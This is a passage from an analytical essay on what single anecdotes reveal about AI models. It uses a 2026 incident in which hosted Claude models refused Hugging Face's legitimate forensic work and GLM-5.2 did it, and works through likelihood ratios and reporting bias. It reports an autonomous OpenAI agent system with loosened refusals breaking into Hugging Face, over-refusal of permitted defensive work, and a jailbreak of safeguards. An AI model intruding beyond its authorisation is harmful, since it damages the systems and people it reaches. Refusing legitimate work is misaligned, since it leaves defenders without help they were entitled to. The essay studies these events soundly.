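# What an Anecdote About One AI Model Beating Another Can and Cannot Tell Us

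## A case from July 2026 and the claims drawn from it

An anecdote about AI models is a report of one or a few cases, collected without a plan fixed in advance. Many such anecdotes describe one model doing a job that another failed at or declined to do. People use these stories to choose products and to argue about regulation. The stories are often true, but it is harder to say what conclusions they support, because the outcome of a single job depends on much besides the model's quality, including the provider's rules, the user's account type, the wording of the request, and chance.

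In July 2026, Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, was investigating a break-in to its own systems. Its staff first tried American commercial models, which blocked much of the work, so they did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Within days, commentators were citing the episode as evidence about how American and Chinese models compare and what the United States should do about its AI safety rules.

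### What Hugging Face reported

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI (2026) later identified the system as a combination of its own models that it was testing internally. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, is the first public account of the response.

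The investigators had a log of the attacker's actions with more than 17,000 events. They wanted to reconstruct the order of events, extract traces that would help defenders recognise the intruder, list the credentials it had touched, and distinguish real damage from decoy activity. To do this, they used analysis agents, programs in which a language model works through a long task in many steps. Hugging Face said the work took hours instead of the usual days.

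The team first tried frontier models, the most capable ones of the time, through commercial APIs. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model, which in this case ran on the provider's computers. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. The company wrote that these systems "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines for the forensic work, which also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

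GLM-5.2 therefore helped with the response only by analyzing the attack after the fact. A separate monitoring system, built on a language model that Hugging Face does not name, had raised the alarm. The company lists closing the vulnerability and rebuilding the affected machines as separate steps, and does not mention GLM-5.2 in either. However, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) credited the model with containing the attack.

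### Capability, refusal and safeguards

Much of the argument over this case is about the difference between what a model can do and what it does when a particular user asks. *Capability* is what a model can do when it tries and someone has set it up well. A *refusal* occurs when the model replies that it will not help, or when the provider's separate filter stops the request before the model produces anything. In both cases, the user gets no analysis and does not learn how good it would have been.

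*Safeguards* are everything developers train into a deployed model or add around it to make it decline requests. Most of the people who wrote about the Hugging Face case call them "guardrails". OpenAI's side of the same incident shows that a model can refuse tasks it is well able to do. To measure what it called the "maximal cyber capabilities" of its models, the company used versions with a reduced tendency to refuse and switched off the classifiers that screen requests in its public products. One of the models tested was GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that the public version of that model has protections designed to block cyber work. Anyone who took the public version's refusals as a sign that the model was poor at security tasks would have been badly wrong.

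*Over-refusal* is the refusal of a legitimate request that the model should have answered. The request in the Hugging Face case was clearly legitimate, since the company was studying a break-in to its own systems. It is less clear that the hosted models should have answered, because a provider that sees only the text of a request has little to go on in telling a defender from an attacker. AsiaOne reported that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches had tricked models into helping them by presenting the work as legitimate defence. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a commentary on the incident, nevertheless treats the matter as settled and refers to "excessive guardrails". The refusal may have been a mistake about this customer even if the rule behind it was reasonable, or the real fault may have been the lack of a quick way to establish who was asking.

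GLM-5.2 is an *open-weight model*, meaning that users can download its parameters (the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves) and run it on their own machines. Z.ai released it in mid-June 2026, and by 25 June the chip company NVIDIA (2026) had published a compressed build under the same MIT licence as the original, which allows commercial and non-commercial use. Hugging Face did not need Z.ai's approval for what it did with its copy, and the investigators' requests did not pass through any filter run by Z.ai.

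### What came out later, and what did not

For eleven days Hugging Face did not say publicly which models had blocked its requests. On 20 July, Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) still referred to an unnamed model from one of the leading US companies. On 27 July Hugging Face published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which covers the intrusion and how the team investigated it with GLM-5.2. Drawing on this account, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reported that the team had first tried Opus and Fable, two Claude models from the American company Anthropic, and that these had "refused a large part of that work".

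That phrase changes the story slightly. In its disclosure of 16 July, the company wrote that it had tried the hosted models and "this did not work", which gave the impression that they had been useless for the task. If Opus and Fable refused a large part of it, they presumably did the rest, and how well they did it might be evidence of their skill. Forlini also narrows the case by naming two models from a single company, Anthropic, whereas in July Hugging Face had written of "providers" in the plural and AsiaOne of leading US models in general.

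AsiaOne noted that Claude Fable 5 routes cybersecurity queries to an older model, so a customer who sends Fable such a query may be dealing with the older model instead. Anthropic did not immediately respond to AsiaOne's request for comment, so only Hugging Face has described the refusals. OpenAI confirmed a different part of the account, that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack with open-source models when OpenAI's staff made contact.

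The disclosure leaves out several details, and Forlini's report on the longer account does not supply them. The text of the prompts is missing, and it would show whether the investigators had explained who they were and what the logs were for. The number of attempts is also missing, and a team that gave up after two blocked requests has learned something different from one that tried two hundred. The type of account matters too, because some providers treat approved security professionals differently from ordinary customers. OpenAI has such a scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, but brought Hugging Face into it only after the break-in. The record does not show what arrangement Hugging Face had with Anthropic at the time.

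The other gaps concern the quality of the work. Hugging Face evidently found GLM-5.2's analysis good enough to use, but it did not disclose how many events the model misread, how many credentials it missed, or how many decoys it took for real. Nor did the company report running Opus or Fable on the same log with their safeguards off, which would show whether the refusing models could have done the job as well or better. The company isn't at fault for these gaps. A security team in the middle of an incident has no reason to run a controlled experiment, and the company disclosed more, and sooner, than it might have. The gaps matter only because other people later used the case for purposes to which the missing details are relevant.

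### Five claims

Those who cited the case used it in support of quite different propositions. Arranged by how far each one goes beyond the record, they are:

1. This happened: hosted models blocked legitimate defensive work, and GLM-5.2 did it.
2. These hosted models refuse such work often.
3. GLM-5.2 is the better model for such work.
4. US models refuse more than Chinese ones.
5. US developers should loosen their safeguards.

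There is good evidence that the episode happened. The account is first-hand, appeared within days, and names the model that did the work. A later document from the same company names the models that did not. OpenAI, which had its own stake in the affair, has not contradicted any of this. The main uncertainty is how much the hosted models refused, since they are described both as having "blocked" requests and as having refused "a large part" of the work.

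One episode cannot show how often such refusals occur. The AI researcher Andrew Ng described a second case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). His team had asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, for a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he had helped to release. By Ng's account, Codex did a decent job of mapping possible lines of attack but declined to go past a certain point, while Claude Code tried to switch to a less capable model. The team completed the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. Ng added that a number of security officers had complained to his team about the same problem with refusals.

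This makes it less likely that Hugging Face ran into a one-off fault, and it brings in a second American company. But the tasks were different. Reviewing one's own source code need not involve much live attack material, so "such work" covers two rather different kinds of request. The word "often" also depends on how many comparable requests the same models answered without trouble, which neither Ng nor Hugging Face has reported.

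Calling GLM-5.2 the better model can mean that it reads attack logs more accurately or that it will actually do the job. For a team in Hugging Face's position, the case is good evidence of the second. It is almost no evidence of greater accuracy, since no one has published a comparison of the models' work on the log. The saving of days comes from comparing the analysis agents with the usual way of working, not with another model. General assessments from the time do not put GLM-5.2 ahead either. Forlini cited a report that it was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and AsiaOne wrote that Chinese open models nearly rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business rests on open models, told Forlini that in the middle of an incident a team cannot have its tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account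 flagged". His complaint is about availability, and it would apply even if the hosted models were better at the analysis.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's official for AI and cryptocurrency, used the case to compare American and Chinese models. He posted it on X and wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on "tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". His comparison rests on only three models, two from Anthropic and one from Z.ai, and Ng's story adds one more on each side. The American models were also hosted, while the Chinese one ran on the user's own machines, so the comparison can't separate the effect of nationality from that of the route of access. Testing an American open-weight model on Hugging Face's servers, or GLM-5.2 through a service that Z.ai itself hosts, would have helped to separate them, but Hugging Face mentions neither test.

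Sacks concluded that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and that the United States was only making itself less competitive. Delangue wrote on X that defenders everywhere need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones". Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, made the argument most carefully, telling AsiaOne that legitimate defenders are at a disadvantage if a safety regime restricts them while attackers can still get capable models elsewhere.

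Olejnik's argument is hard to resist if the safeguards barely hinder attackers, but if they stop or slow many, that benefit has to be weighed against the harm to defenders. The Hugging Face case cannot settle which is true. After the first round of commentary, it emerged that the intruder was a set of OpenAI's models with their refusals turned down for a test, not a criminal who had picked an unrestricted model over a restricted one. The US government had also recently worried about the opposite problem. Forlini reported that in June it had used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving reports of a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, affecting Fable's handling of cyber tasks.

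Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, accepted only part of Sacks's case. He told AsiaOne that the safeguards on US models do create an opening for competitors, "but the answer is not simply to remove them". He wanted the American companies to replace a single refusal rule for everyone with controlled access, so that what a model will do depends on who is using it. Hugging Face's own disclosure was more cautious than most of the claims people based on it. "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," the company wrote, adding that it was passing its experience on to the providers. Delangue's call for models without restrictions, which AsiaOne reported a week later, does not fit easily with that statement.

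The claims are listed by how far they go beyond the record, but they don't each depend on the one before. American safeguards might deserve loosening even if Chinese models refused just as often. American models might refuse more often and be right to do so. GLM-5.2 could be the weaker analyst and still be the sensible choice for a team that has no other model it can run. Hugging Face's practical lesson, to have a capable model vetted and ready on one's own machines before an incident, requires only that this happened once and could happen again. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published on 20 July, turned that lesson into a guide to self-hosting, which a security team could follow even if it disagreed with Sacks about everything else.

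Evidence for one of these claims therefore does not automatically support the others, so we have to ask separately what further evidence each one needs.

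## What a single result can and cannot establish

The further evidence a claim needs depends largely on its logical form. An *existence claim* is a claim that something can happen, for example that a model can reconstruct an attack from a log. A *universal claim* is a claim that something always or never happens, for example that a model never refuses such work. A *rate claim* states how frequently something happens, either with a number or with a loose word such as "often". A *comparison* ranks one model above another. One verified case is enough to prove an existence claim or refute a universal one, but it provides little evidence about a rate or a comparison.

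| Kind of claim | Example | Effect of one verified case |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | GLM-5.2 can analyse a real attack log | Proves it, for a log like that one |
| Universal | Hosted models never block a legitimate defender | Refutes it, if the case is a counterexample |
| Rate | Hosted models often block defenders | Rules out a rate of zero and little else |
| Comparison | GLM-5.2 reads attack logs better than Fable | Shifts the odds slightly, or not at all |

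"The Hugging Face episode happened" is an existence claim. "Hosted models often refuse such work" is a claim about a rate, and "GLM-5.2 is the better model" is a comparison. "US models refuse more than Chinese ones" compares two rates, each averaged over many models and types of request, so it needs the most data. The call to loosen American safeguards is a recommendation, so it depends on a value judgement as well as on rates.

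Universal claims are the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough, but people seldom mean them literally. Opus and Fable refused much of Hugging Face's log analysis, so it is false that they never refuse legitimate defensive work. If they completed the rest, it is also false that they always refuse it. But someone who said "never" can weaken the claim to "hardly ever", and the same counterexample is almost no evidence against that. Likewise, a single refusal by GLM-5.2 would refute David Sacks's remark that Chinese models handle such tasks "without issue" if he meant it universally, but would barely count against it if he meant what usually happens.

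Showing that an AI model can do something can matter a great deal even if the model usually fails. According to Forlini, most of the 17,600 actions that the intruding agent took against Hugging Face failed, but the rest were enough for it to break in.

A result is verified only if someone has checked the output, the named model produced it, and the description is no broader than the event. The second condition needs checking because a product can pass a request to another model. Hugging Face's experience shows that GLM-5.2 could produce a usable analysis of one long log from one intrusion. "GLM-5.2 can do incident forensics" is probably a safe generalisation from that, but other intrusions leave different traces.

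### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A model that completes a task evidently had enough skill, a good enough setup and enough effort. When a model fails, any of the three may have fallen short, and the result alone does not show which.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on using test results to improve models, says a model can fail a test item without having a real weakness, because of a fluke in generating the answer, ambiguous wording, or an error by the software that reads the answer. It calls such a failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis", and accepts a weakness as real only when the model fails consistently on items of similar structure. The paper also defines capability as a stable pattern of performance, a stricter standard by which one success would not establish capability either. The disagreement is partly verbal,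 since "capability" can ordinarily mean either "can do it" or "can be relied on to do it", but a reader of an anecdote should know which one the teller means.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a made-up example to distinguish lost ability from unreliability. A model attempts ten tasks four times each, and at first it solves nine of them every time and the tenth never. Then its score drops. If it now solves six tasks every time and four never, it has lost the ability to do three tasks. If it still solves nine tasks at least once each but none on all four attempts, it has lost no ability but has become unreliable. The paper tracks the difference with a ceiling, the share of tasks solved at least once, and a floor, the share solved every time. In the unreliable case, the ceiling stays at 90% and the floor falls to zero. A person who saw only one failed attempt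 could not tell which of the two had happened.

On long jobs, an early mistake can also spoil everything after it. Suppose a model analysing an intrusion names the wrong credentials as stolen. It may be bad at recognising stolen credentials, or it may have put the events in the wrong order an hour earlier and reasoned correctly from there. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, describes a way to tell which. The tester measures performance on a step as it naturally occurs, then again after supplying correct answers to the steps it depends on. In this example, the tester would give the model a correct timeline and ask again. A large improvement means the earlier steps caused the failure. If the model still does badly, the problem is probably in the step itself.

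A low score can also come from a refusal rather than inability, so two models can both score badly when only one of them made a serious attempt. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), which tests reasoning about shapes and space, used a second model to sort low-scoring attempts into five kinds of failure, one of which was declining the task or returning an empty answer. On one problem, which asked for a set of points to be joined into triangles under a certain rule, the model being tested called the computation infeasible and returned no triangles. GPT-5.2 had a larger share of such forfeits than the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models in the test. The model that sorted the failures was itself a version of GPT-5.2, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution.

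A single success can be much stronger evidence about a model's skill than a single failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the necessary skill completes a certain log analysis 60% of the time, and a model without it reaches an acceptable answer by luck 5% of the time. The weight of a result is its *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another. A success is 60/5, or 12, times more probable if the model has the skill, while a failure is only 95/40, or about 2.4, times more probable if the model lacks it.

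If a filter then blocks nine requests in ten, whatever the model's skill, the two success rates fall to 6% and 0.5%, so a success still has a likelihood ratio of 12. Failures now occur 94% of the time with the skill and 99.5% of the time without it. Their ratio drops to 1.06, which makes them almost worthless as evidence about skill. If the user can see that the filter caused a particular failure, the ratio for that failure is exactly 1. That is the ratio for Opus's and Fable's failures on the part of the log that their safeguards kept them from analysing.

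The 5% for lucky success is the weak point in the argument, because luck is much more common on some tasks. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which agents locate the cause of a fault in data, checks whether the evidence an agent found supports its answer. Between 15% and 23% of each model's correct answers lacked that support. Stronger models showed no clear advantage on this measure, and because they gave more correct answers, they also gave more unsupported ones in total. Correctly identifying a cause is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks. A timeline of thousands of events is much harder to get right by guessing, which strengthens the case for GLM-5.2, but only to the extent that someone at Hugging Face checked the timeline against the log.

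Repeated failures can also be strong evidence that a model can't do a task. If several competent people have tried the model with good tools and clear instructions, and it has failed every time without refusing, most other explanations have been ruled out. Anecdotes seldom include such a series of deliberate attempts.

### What one win shows about which model is better

Suppose that model A succeeds on 70% of tasks of some kind and model B on 60%, independently of each other. When both try the same task, both succeed 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6) and both fail 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4). A alone succeeds 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4), and B alone 18% (0.3 × 0.6).

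In nearly all the anecdotes people pass on, one model succeeds and the other fails, which we can call a *decisive result*. In this example, 46% of trials are decisive, and B, the weaker model, wins 18 of every 46 decisive trials, or 39%. A true story of B beating A would therefore not be surprising.

Suppose someone knows that one model is the 70% model and the other the 60% model, but not which is which. A win for A has a probability of 28% if A is the better model and 18% if B is, so the likelihood ratio is 28/18, or about 1.56. Multiplying even odds by 1.56 shows that one win for A should raise this person's probability that A is better from 50% to 61%.

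Each decisive win for A multiplies the odds that A is the better model by 1.56, so five in a row bring the odds to about 9 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. That is respectable evidence, but it is hard to get. Fewer than half of trials are decisive, so five decisive results take about eleven tasks on average, and even the better model wins the first five in a row only about 8% of the time. A mixed record is much more likely. Each win for B cancels one for A, and A must be seven decisive wins ahead before the probability passes 95%.

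The likelihood ratio of 1.56 depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is that the models' successes are independent. Models often find the same tasks hard, and then their successes overlap more than chance would produce. If both succeed on 55% of tasks instead of 42%, with their overall scores unchanged, A alone succeeds on 15% and B alone on 5%. Decisive results become rarer, but each now has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the hypothesis is that A can do everything B can do and more, a single win for B refutes it. If the models have complementary strengths, the ratio falls below 1.56.

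The other assumption is the size of the gap. If the rates are 95% and 5% instead of 70% and 60%, a single decisive win has a likelihood ratio of 361. A gap that wide between two leading models is implausible for accuracy on a hard task. It may be realistic for willingness to accept the task, because a filter can block nearly every request that contains live attack code, and a model on the user's own machine may have no filter. The Hugging Face story is therefore much better evidence about willingness than about accuracy.

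Strictly, it isn't a decisive result about accuracy, since the hosted models did not attempt the work they refused. The arithmetic also holds only if we were as likely to hear about a win for B as a win for A, which is rarely true of stories people choose to tell.

### What one refusal shows about how often a model refuses

A *refusal rate* is the share of a defined set of requests that a model refuses over a stated number of runs. Someone who has no idea what the rate is might start with a uniform prior, treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. They then send one request, and the model refuses it.

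Higher rates make a refusal more probable, so observing one gives them proportionally more weight. After the refusal, the probability that the true rate lies below any value *x* is *x*². A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the square root of 0.025, about 16%, to the square root of 0.975, about 99%. That range includes both a model that refuses one such request in six and a model that refuses practically all of them. The probability that the model refuses more than half the time has risen from 50% to 75%, which is some evidence but not enough to justify the word "often" in a report to a regulator.

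Even the lower limit of 16% depends heavily on the starting point. If the same person had first seen the model answer 99 comparable requests, one refusal after that would leave an expected refusal rate of about 2%. Security teams that use hosted models every day may have such a history, but they seldom mention it when they describe the refusal that annoyed them.

The usual formula for a margin of error fails here. Applied to one refusal in one try, it gives a rate of 100%, plus or minus zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the formula relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to averages of many independent samples, while the samples in language model evaluations are often few and not independent. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals, such as the one above, or classical methods suited to small samples. It also warns against the bootstrap, which estimates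 uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. With a single observation, every resample is that same observation.

A model that answers 20 requests in a row without a refusal could still refuse about one in seven requests of that kind. If the true refusal rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest refusal rate that is still plausible after *n* tries without a refusal. For 20 tries, that rate is 13.9%.

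The *rule of three* is a shortcut for estimating the upper 95% limit on an event's rate, which is roughly 3/*n* after *n* tries without the event. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3, and the rule also uses the fact that the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 20 tries the shortcut gives 15%, close to the exact figure. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 tries with no refusals.

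In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting that new keyhole operations had caused no serious harm. They took published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, and calculated how high the true risk could still be. Depending on the size of the series, it could be as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare such an operation the method of choice on the basis of a single study.

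The same caution applies to GLM-5.2. Hugging Face mentions no refusals by it, but does not give the number of requests. An analysis of 17,000 events could well have involved several hundred. If GLM-5.2 received 300 and answered them all, the rule of three would put its refusal rate below 1%. But these requests would all have concerned one attack and come from one team's analysis agents, presumably with much the same instructions, so they would amount to far fewer than 300 independent tries. Dependence also weakens the evidence against the hosted models. If one recurring piece of malicious code set off their filters, it could account for most of the refused work, and the refusal of "a large part" of one investigation would then be weak evidence about the next.

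Drug regulators face a similar problem with the many unsolicited reports of side effects they receive from doctors and patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to decide how common a side effect is. The preferred method is the rule of three, which sets an upper limit on the rate using trials in which nobody observed the effect. The review notes that this can make a very rare effect look more common than it is, since an upper limit is not an estimate. But the limit is based on a known number of patients, while unsolicited reports lack that total, just as complaints about refusals lack a known number of requests.

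### When one case is enough

Doctors rely on controlled trials more than most professions do, and some have worked out when a trial is unnecessary. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother closes the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out at once.

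To measure how convincing this is, they suppose that the bead had been stuck for two hours, or 720 ten-second periods, and note that the kiss worked within one. They count the earlier removals as a half instead of zero, to avoid dividing by zero, and find that the rate of removal with the kiss was 1,440 times the rate without it. If the kiss did nothing, the chance of the bead coming loose in exactly that period would be 1 in 720. Simulations they cite suggest that hidden differences between treated and untreated patients have to be implausibly large to produce ratios beyond 5 or 10. They therefore propose, as a rule of thumb, that an effect is very probably real if the ratio is above 10 and the probability of getting the result by chance is below 1%.

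The argument works only when the condition would otherwise stay the same. A stuck bead stays stuck, so a sudden change after treatment needs an explanation. Asthma and migraine come and go by themselves, so a patient who improves after taking a pill may have been about to improve anyway. Glasziou and colleagues also point to hormone replacement therapy, where the apparent effect was a ratio of only about 2 and weaker forms of evidence badly misled doctors. The likelihood ratio of 1.56 from a single win by a 70% model over a 60% model measures something different, but it is similarly weak evidence, and one case is as likely to mislead as to inform.

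By these criteria, the background in the Hugging Face case was quiet enough, since the log would have stayed unanalysed if nobody had worked on it. If the team could get nothing from the hosted models on the blocked material and had a usable timeline within hours of switching, then the switch worked, and no trial is needed to show it. The size of the speedup is less certain. "Hours instead of days" might mean six hours instead of three eight-hour working days, a ratio of 4, or six hours instead of three days around the clock, a ratio of 12.

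The case also differs from the bead in that the team changed the model and the route of access together, so the large effect can only be attributed to the combination. Glasziou and colleagues make a related distinction about an operation for severe heartburn. Abnormal test results fell from 95% of patients to 5%, so the operation obviously works, but they want randomised trials to determine whether it works better than drugs or other operations. Similarly, GLM-5.2 obviously worked, but whether it works better than Opus remains open.

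A small amount of data could establish a dramatic difference in refusals. Suppose Hugging Face had reported that the hosted models blocked seven of ten requests and that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten comparable ones. With the same half-correction, the ratio is 14. If the requests are independent, the probability of so uneven a split by chance is about 0.3% under a standard test. This result would pass both parts of the rule. Hugging Face may well have such counts in its logs.

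Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, go further and argue that some single reports need no confirmation at all. Aronson was a clinical pharmacologist at Oxford and Hauben worked on drug safety at Pfizer, and their subject was harm from medicines. They accept a report as definitive in four situations:

- The injury physically consists of the drug, as when a kidney stone turns out to be made mostly of triamterene, a medicine that increases urine flow.
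- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as with mouth ulcers where a patient has held an aspirin.
- A controlled test on the patient reproduces the reaction.
- An infection comes from the very organism that was in the product.

They compare these to crimes in which someone catches the suspect red-handed, sees the crime happen, re-enacts it, or finds the suspect's DNA everywhere. In each situation, the evidence carries a mark that only one cause could have left, so a single case is enough. They caution that a stone with only a little triamterene in it may have formed for other reasons and picked up the drug later.

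A block notice meets this standard quite well, because the provider's own software produces it in reply to a particular request, and nothing else normally does. Someone who has both the notice and the request has definitive evidence that this provider blocked this request on that date. A vague or poor answer is weaker evidence, because a safeguard, a weak model or a muddled prompt may have caused it. Hugging Face did not reproduce any notices in its disclosure, so outsiders have the company's word that there were blocks, which is good evidence but less direct than the notice itself.

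A team might also receive a genuine block notice but change models mainly for another reason, such as keeping stolen credentials on its own machines. Attributing the switch mainly to the block would then be wrong. Hugging Face says it switched because of the blocks and describes data privacy as a second benefit, which rules this out fairly clearly.

The cause of the blocks is less certain. The company attributes them to the attack commands and malicious code in its requests, which is plausible, but it does not describe testing this. To do so, the team could resend a blocked request unchanged, then without the malicious code, and then with the code restored. If the request was blocked only when it contained the code, that would establish the code as the cause for that request.

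None of this would establish how often blocks occur. Aronson and Hauben say of their own examples that even when a single report proves a drug caused an injury, measuring the risk takes separate data. For refusals, that means counting comparable requests from legitimate defenders, including the unreported ones that went through without trouble. Hugging Face could count its own requests. The providers process everyone's requests, so they could produce the wider figure, although they would also have to work out which requests came from defenders.

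## How the choice of which stories get told changes their weight

The likelihood ratios so far assume that the reader would have heard about the result whichever way it went. That is true of a team reading its own logs, but not of someone who learned of the Hugging Face episode from a news site or a post on X, because if the first model had simply done the work, there would have been no story about models to pass on. Such a reader has observed that this story reached them. The probability of that depends on what happened, who tried which model, who wrote about it, and what other people chose to repeat. Two readers can accept the same facts and rightly draw different conclusions if they learned those facts in different ways.

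### The same fact under different reporting rules

The Monty Hall problem is the standard illustration. A contestant picks door 1 of three, knowing that one door has money behind it. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers a switch to door 3. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that the right choice depends on the rule the host follows, even though the contestant sees the same empty door in every case. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant has not picked, switching wins two times in three, because the first pick was wrong two times in three. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to have the money. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses.

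Yudkowsky's main argument is about a "clever arguer", someone hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer says only true things but chooses which ones to say. If boxes with diamonds more often carry a blue stamp, and this box has one, the stamp is real evidence. Yet an arguer with enough kinds of sign to choose from could say something favourable about any box, so a listener who took each point at face value would believe whatever the arguer wanted. Yudkowsky says the listener should treat the statement itself as the evidence, and ask how likely someone with the arguer's rule for choosing what to say would be to make it.

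A coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Zack Davis's essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* works out how this report should change the odds under two rules. If the reporter had decided beforehand to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds, giving 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16. The same true report therefore raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 50% to 89% under the first rule and lowers it to 6% under the second.

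In *Updating Probabilities*, Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern show that a reader can ignore the reporting rule, and treat hearing a fact as equivalent to learning that it is true, if and only if the chance of receiving that report was the same in every possible situation in which the fact holds. They find that this condition holds rather rarely. In one of their examples, prisoner *a* knows that two of the three prisoners *a*, *b* and *c* will die, and asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will. Suppose the jailer avoids naming *c* whenever he can. If he names *c* anyway, he must have had no choice, so *a* learns that *b* will live as well as that *c* will die.

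This advice is hard to apply because readers seldom know the rule that determined which stories got told. In the first comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked what the typical filters are in particular areas of life. Nobody has measured the filters on stories about AI models, but we can work out how large their effect could be.

### One story from many teams

In some stories, model B refuses a legitimate task and model A completes it. Suppose each team has a 0.1% chance of producing such a story in a given month if these refusals are rare, and a 0.5% chance if they are more common. If someone picks one team in advance, follows it for the month and sees it happen, that is evidence for the higher rate, with a likelihood ratio of 5.

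Most readers learn only that at least one team somewhere has such a story, because they have not picked a particular team. If there are *n* independent teams and each has a chance *p* of having one, the probability of at least one story is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the ratio depends on *n*.

| Teams that could have produced a story | Chance of at least one, at 0.1% each | Chance of at least one, at 0.5% each | Likelihood ratio |
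|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 4.9 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39.4% | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.3% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

With 10,000 teams, a story was practically certain under either hypothesis, so hearing that one exists doesn't help the reader choose between them. A story from one of ten teams whose work the reader follows anyway keeps nearly all its weight as evidence.

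Knowing which company a famous story came from does not restore the story's weight as evidence for the higher rate. That company was five times more likely to have a story to tell if the higher rate is correct, but with 10,000 teams, the higher rate also predicts about 50 stories instead of 10. If one of these becomes famous more or less by luck, this company's story has about a 1 in 50 chance of being the one, instead of 1 in 10, so the two factors of five cancel. Names, dates and technical detail help to establish that the event happened, but they do not restore the lost weight either.

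Counting the stories helps distinguish the two rates. With 1,000 teams, the expected number of stories is one at the lower rate and five at the higher rate. If there were exactly five, the ratio is about 58 in favour of the higher rate. If there was exactly one, the ratio is about 11 in favour of the lower rate, even though hearing only that a story exists favours the higher rate. The count at which the evidence starts to favour the higher rate is between two and three stories for 1,000 teams and about 25 for 10,000, so a count is hard to interpret without the number of teams. The number of teams is useful even without a count. A reader who thinks 100 teams and 10,000 teams equally likely gets a ratio of only about 1.3 from hearing that a story exists. Learning that there were 100 raises it to 4.1.

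These figures assume that the reader hears every story. If only one in ten reaches the reader, 10,000 teams give the same results as 1,000 did. The figures also assume that the teams' experiences are independent, which is doubtful. Many teams use the same few models behind the same filters, and one change to a filter could block dozens of them in a week. Teams that succeed and fail together behave like a smaller number of teams, so a single story has somewhat more weight than the table shows, and a cluster of five has less.

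Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion about counting in the discussion under his essay. He told a commenter, who had proposed lowering the estimate as soon as a clever arguer begins, that it should start at 50%, rise with each point, and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because stopping rules out further points. A campaigner who has asked 1,000 teams for cases and publishes one is like an arguer who has stopped. But the estimate should drop sharply only if the arguer stopped for lack of material. Another commenter observed that if lightning killed the arguer just after he announced his conclusion, the estimate should hardly move. The first people to cite the Hugging Face case wrote within days of it, before they could have collected many others, so their short lists are poor evidence that such cases are rare.

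### Many true stories and no rate

A long list of stories can mislead if the number of possible cases is large enough. Scott Alexander's essay *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) opens with dozens of news reports about cardiologists who performed needless operations for money, harassed their staff or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. Alexander then admits that he chose the profession more or less at random, after a cardiologist yelled at him. As far as he knows, cardiologists are no less ethical than anyone else. He found so many cases because he looked for them in a large profession.

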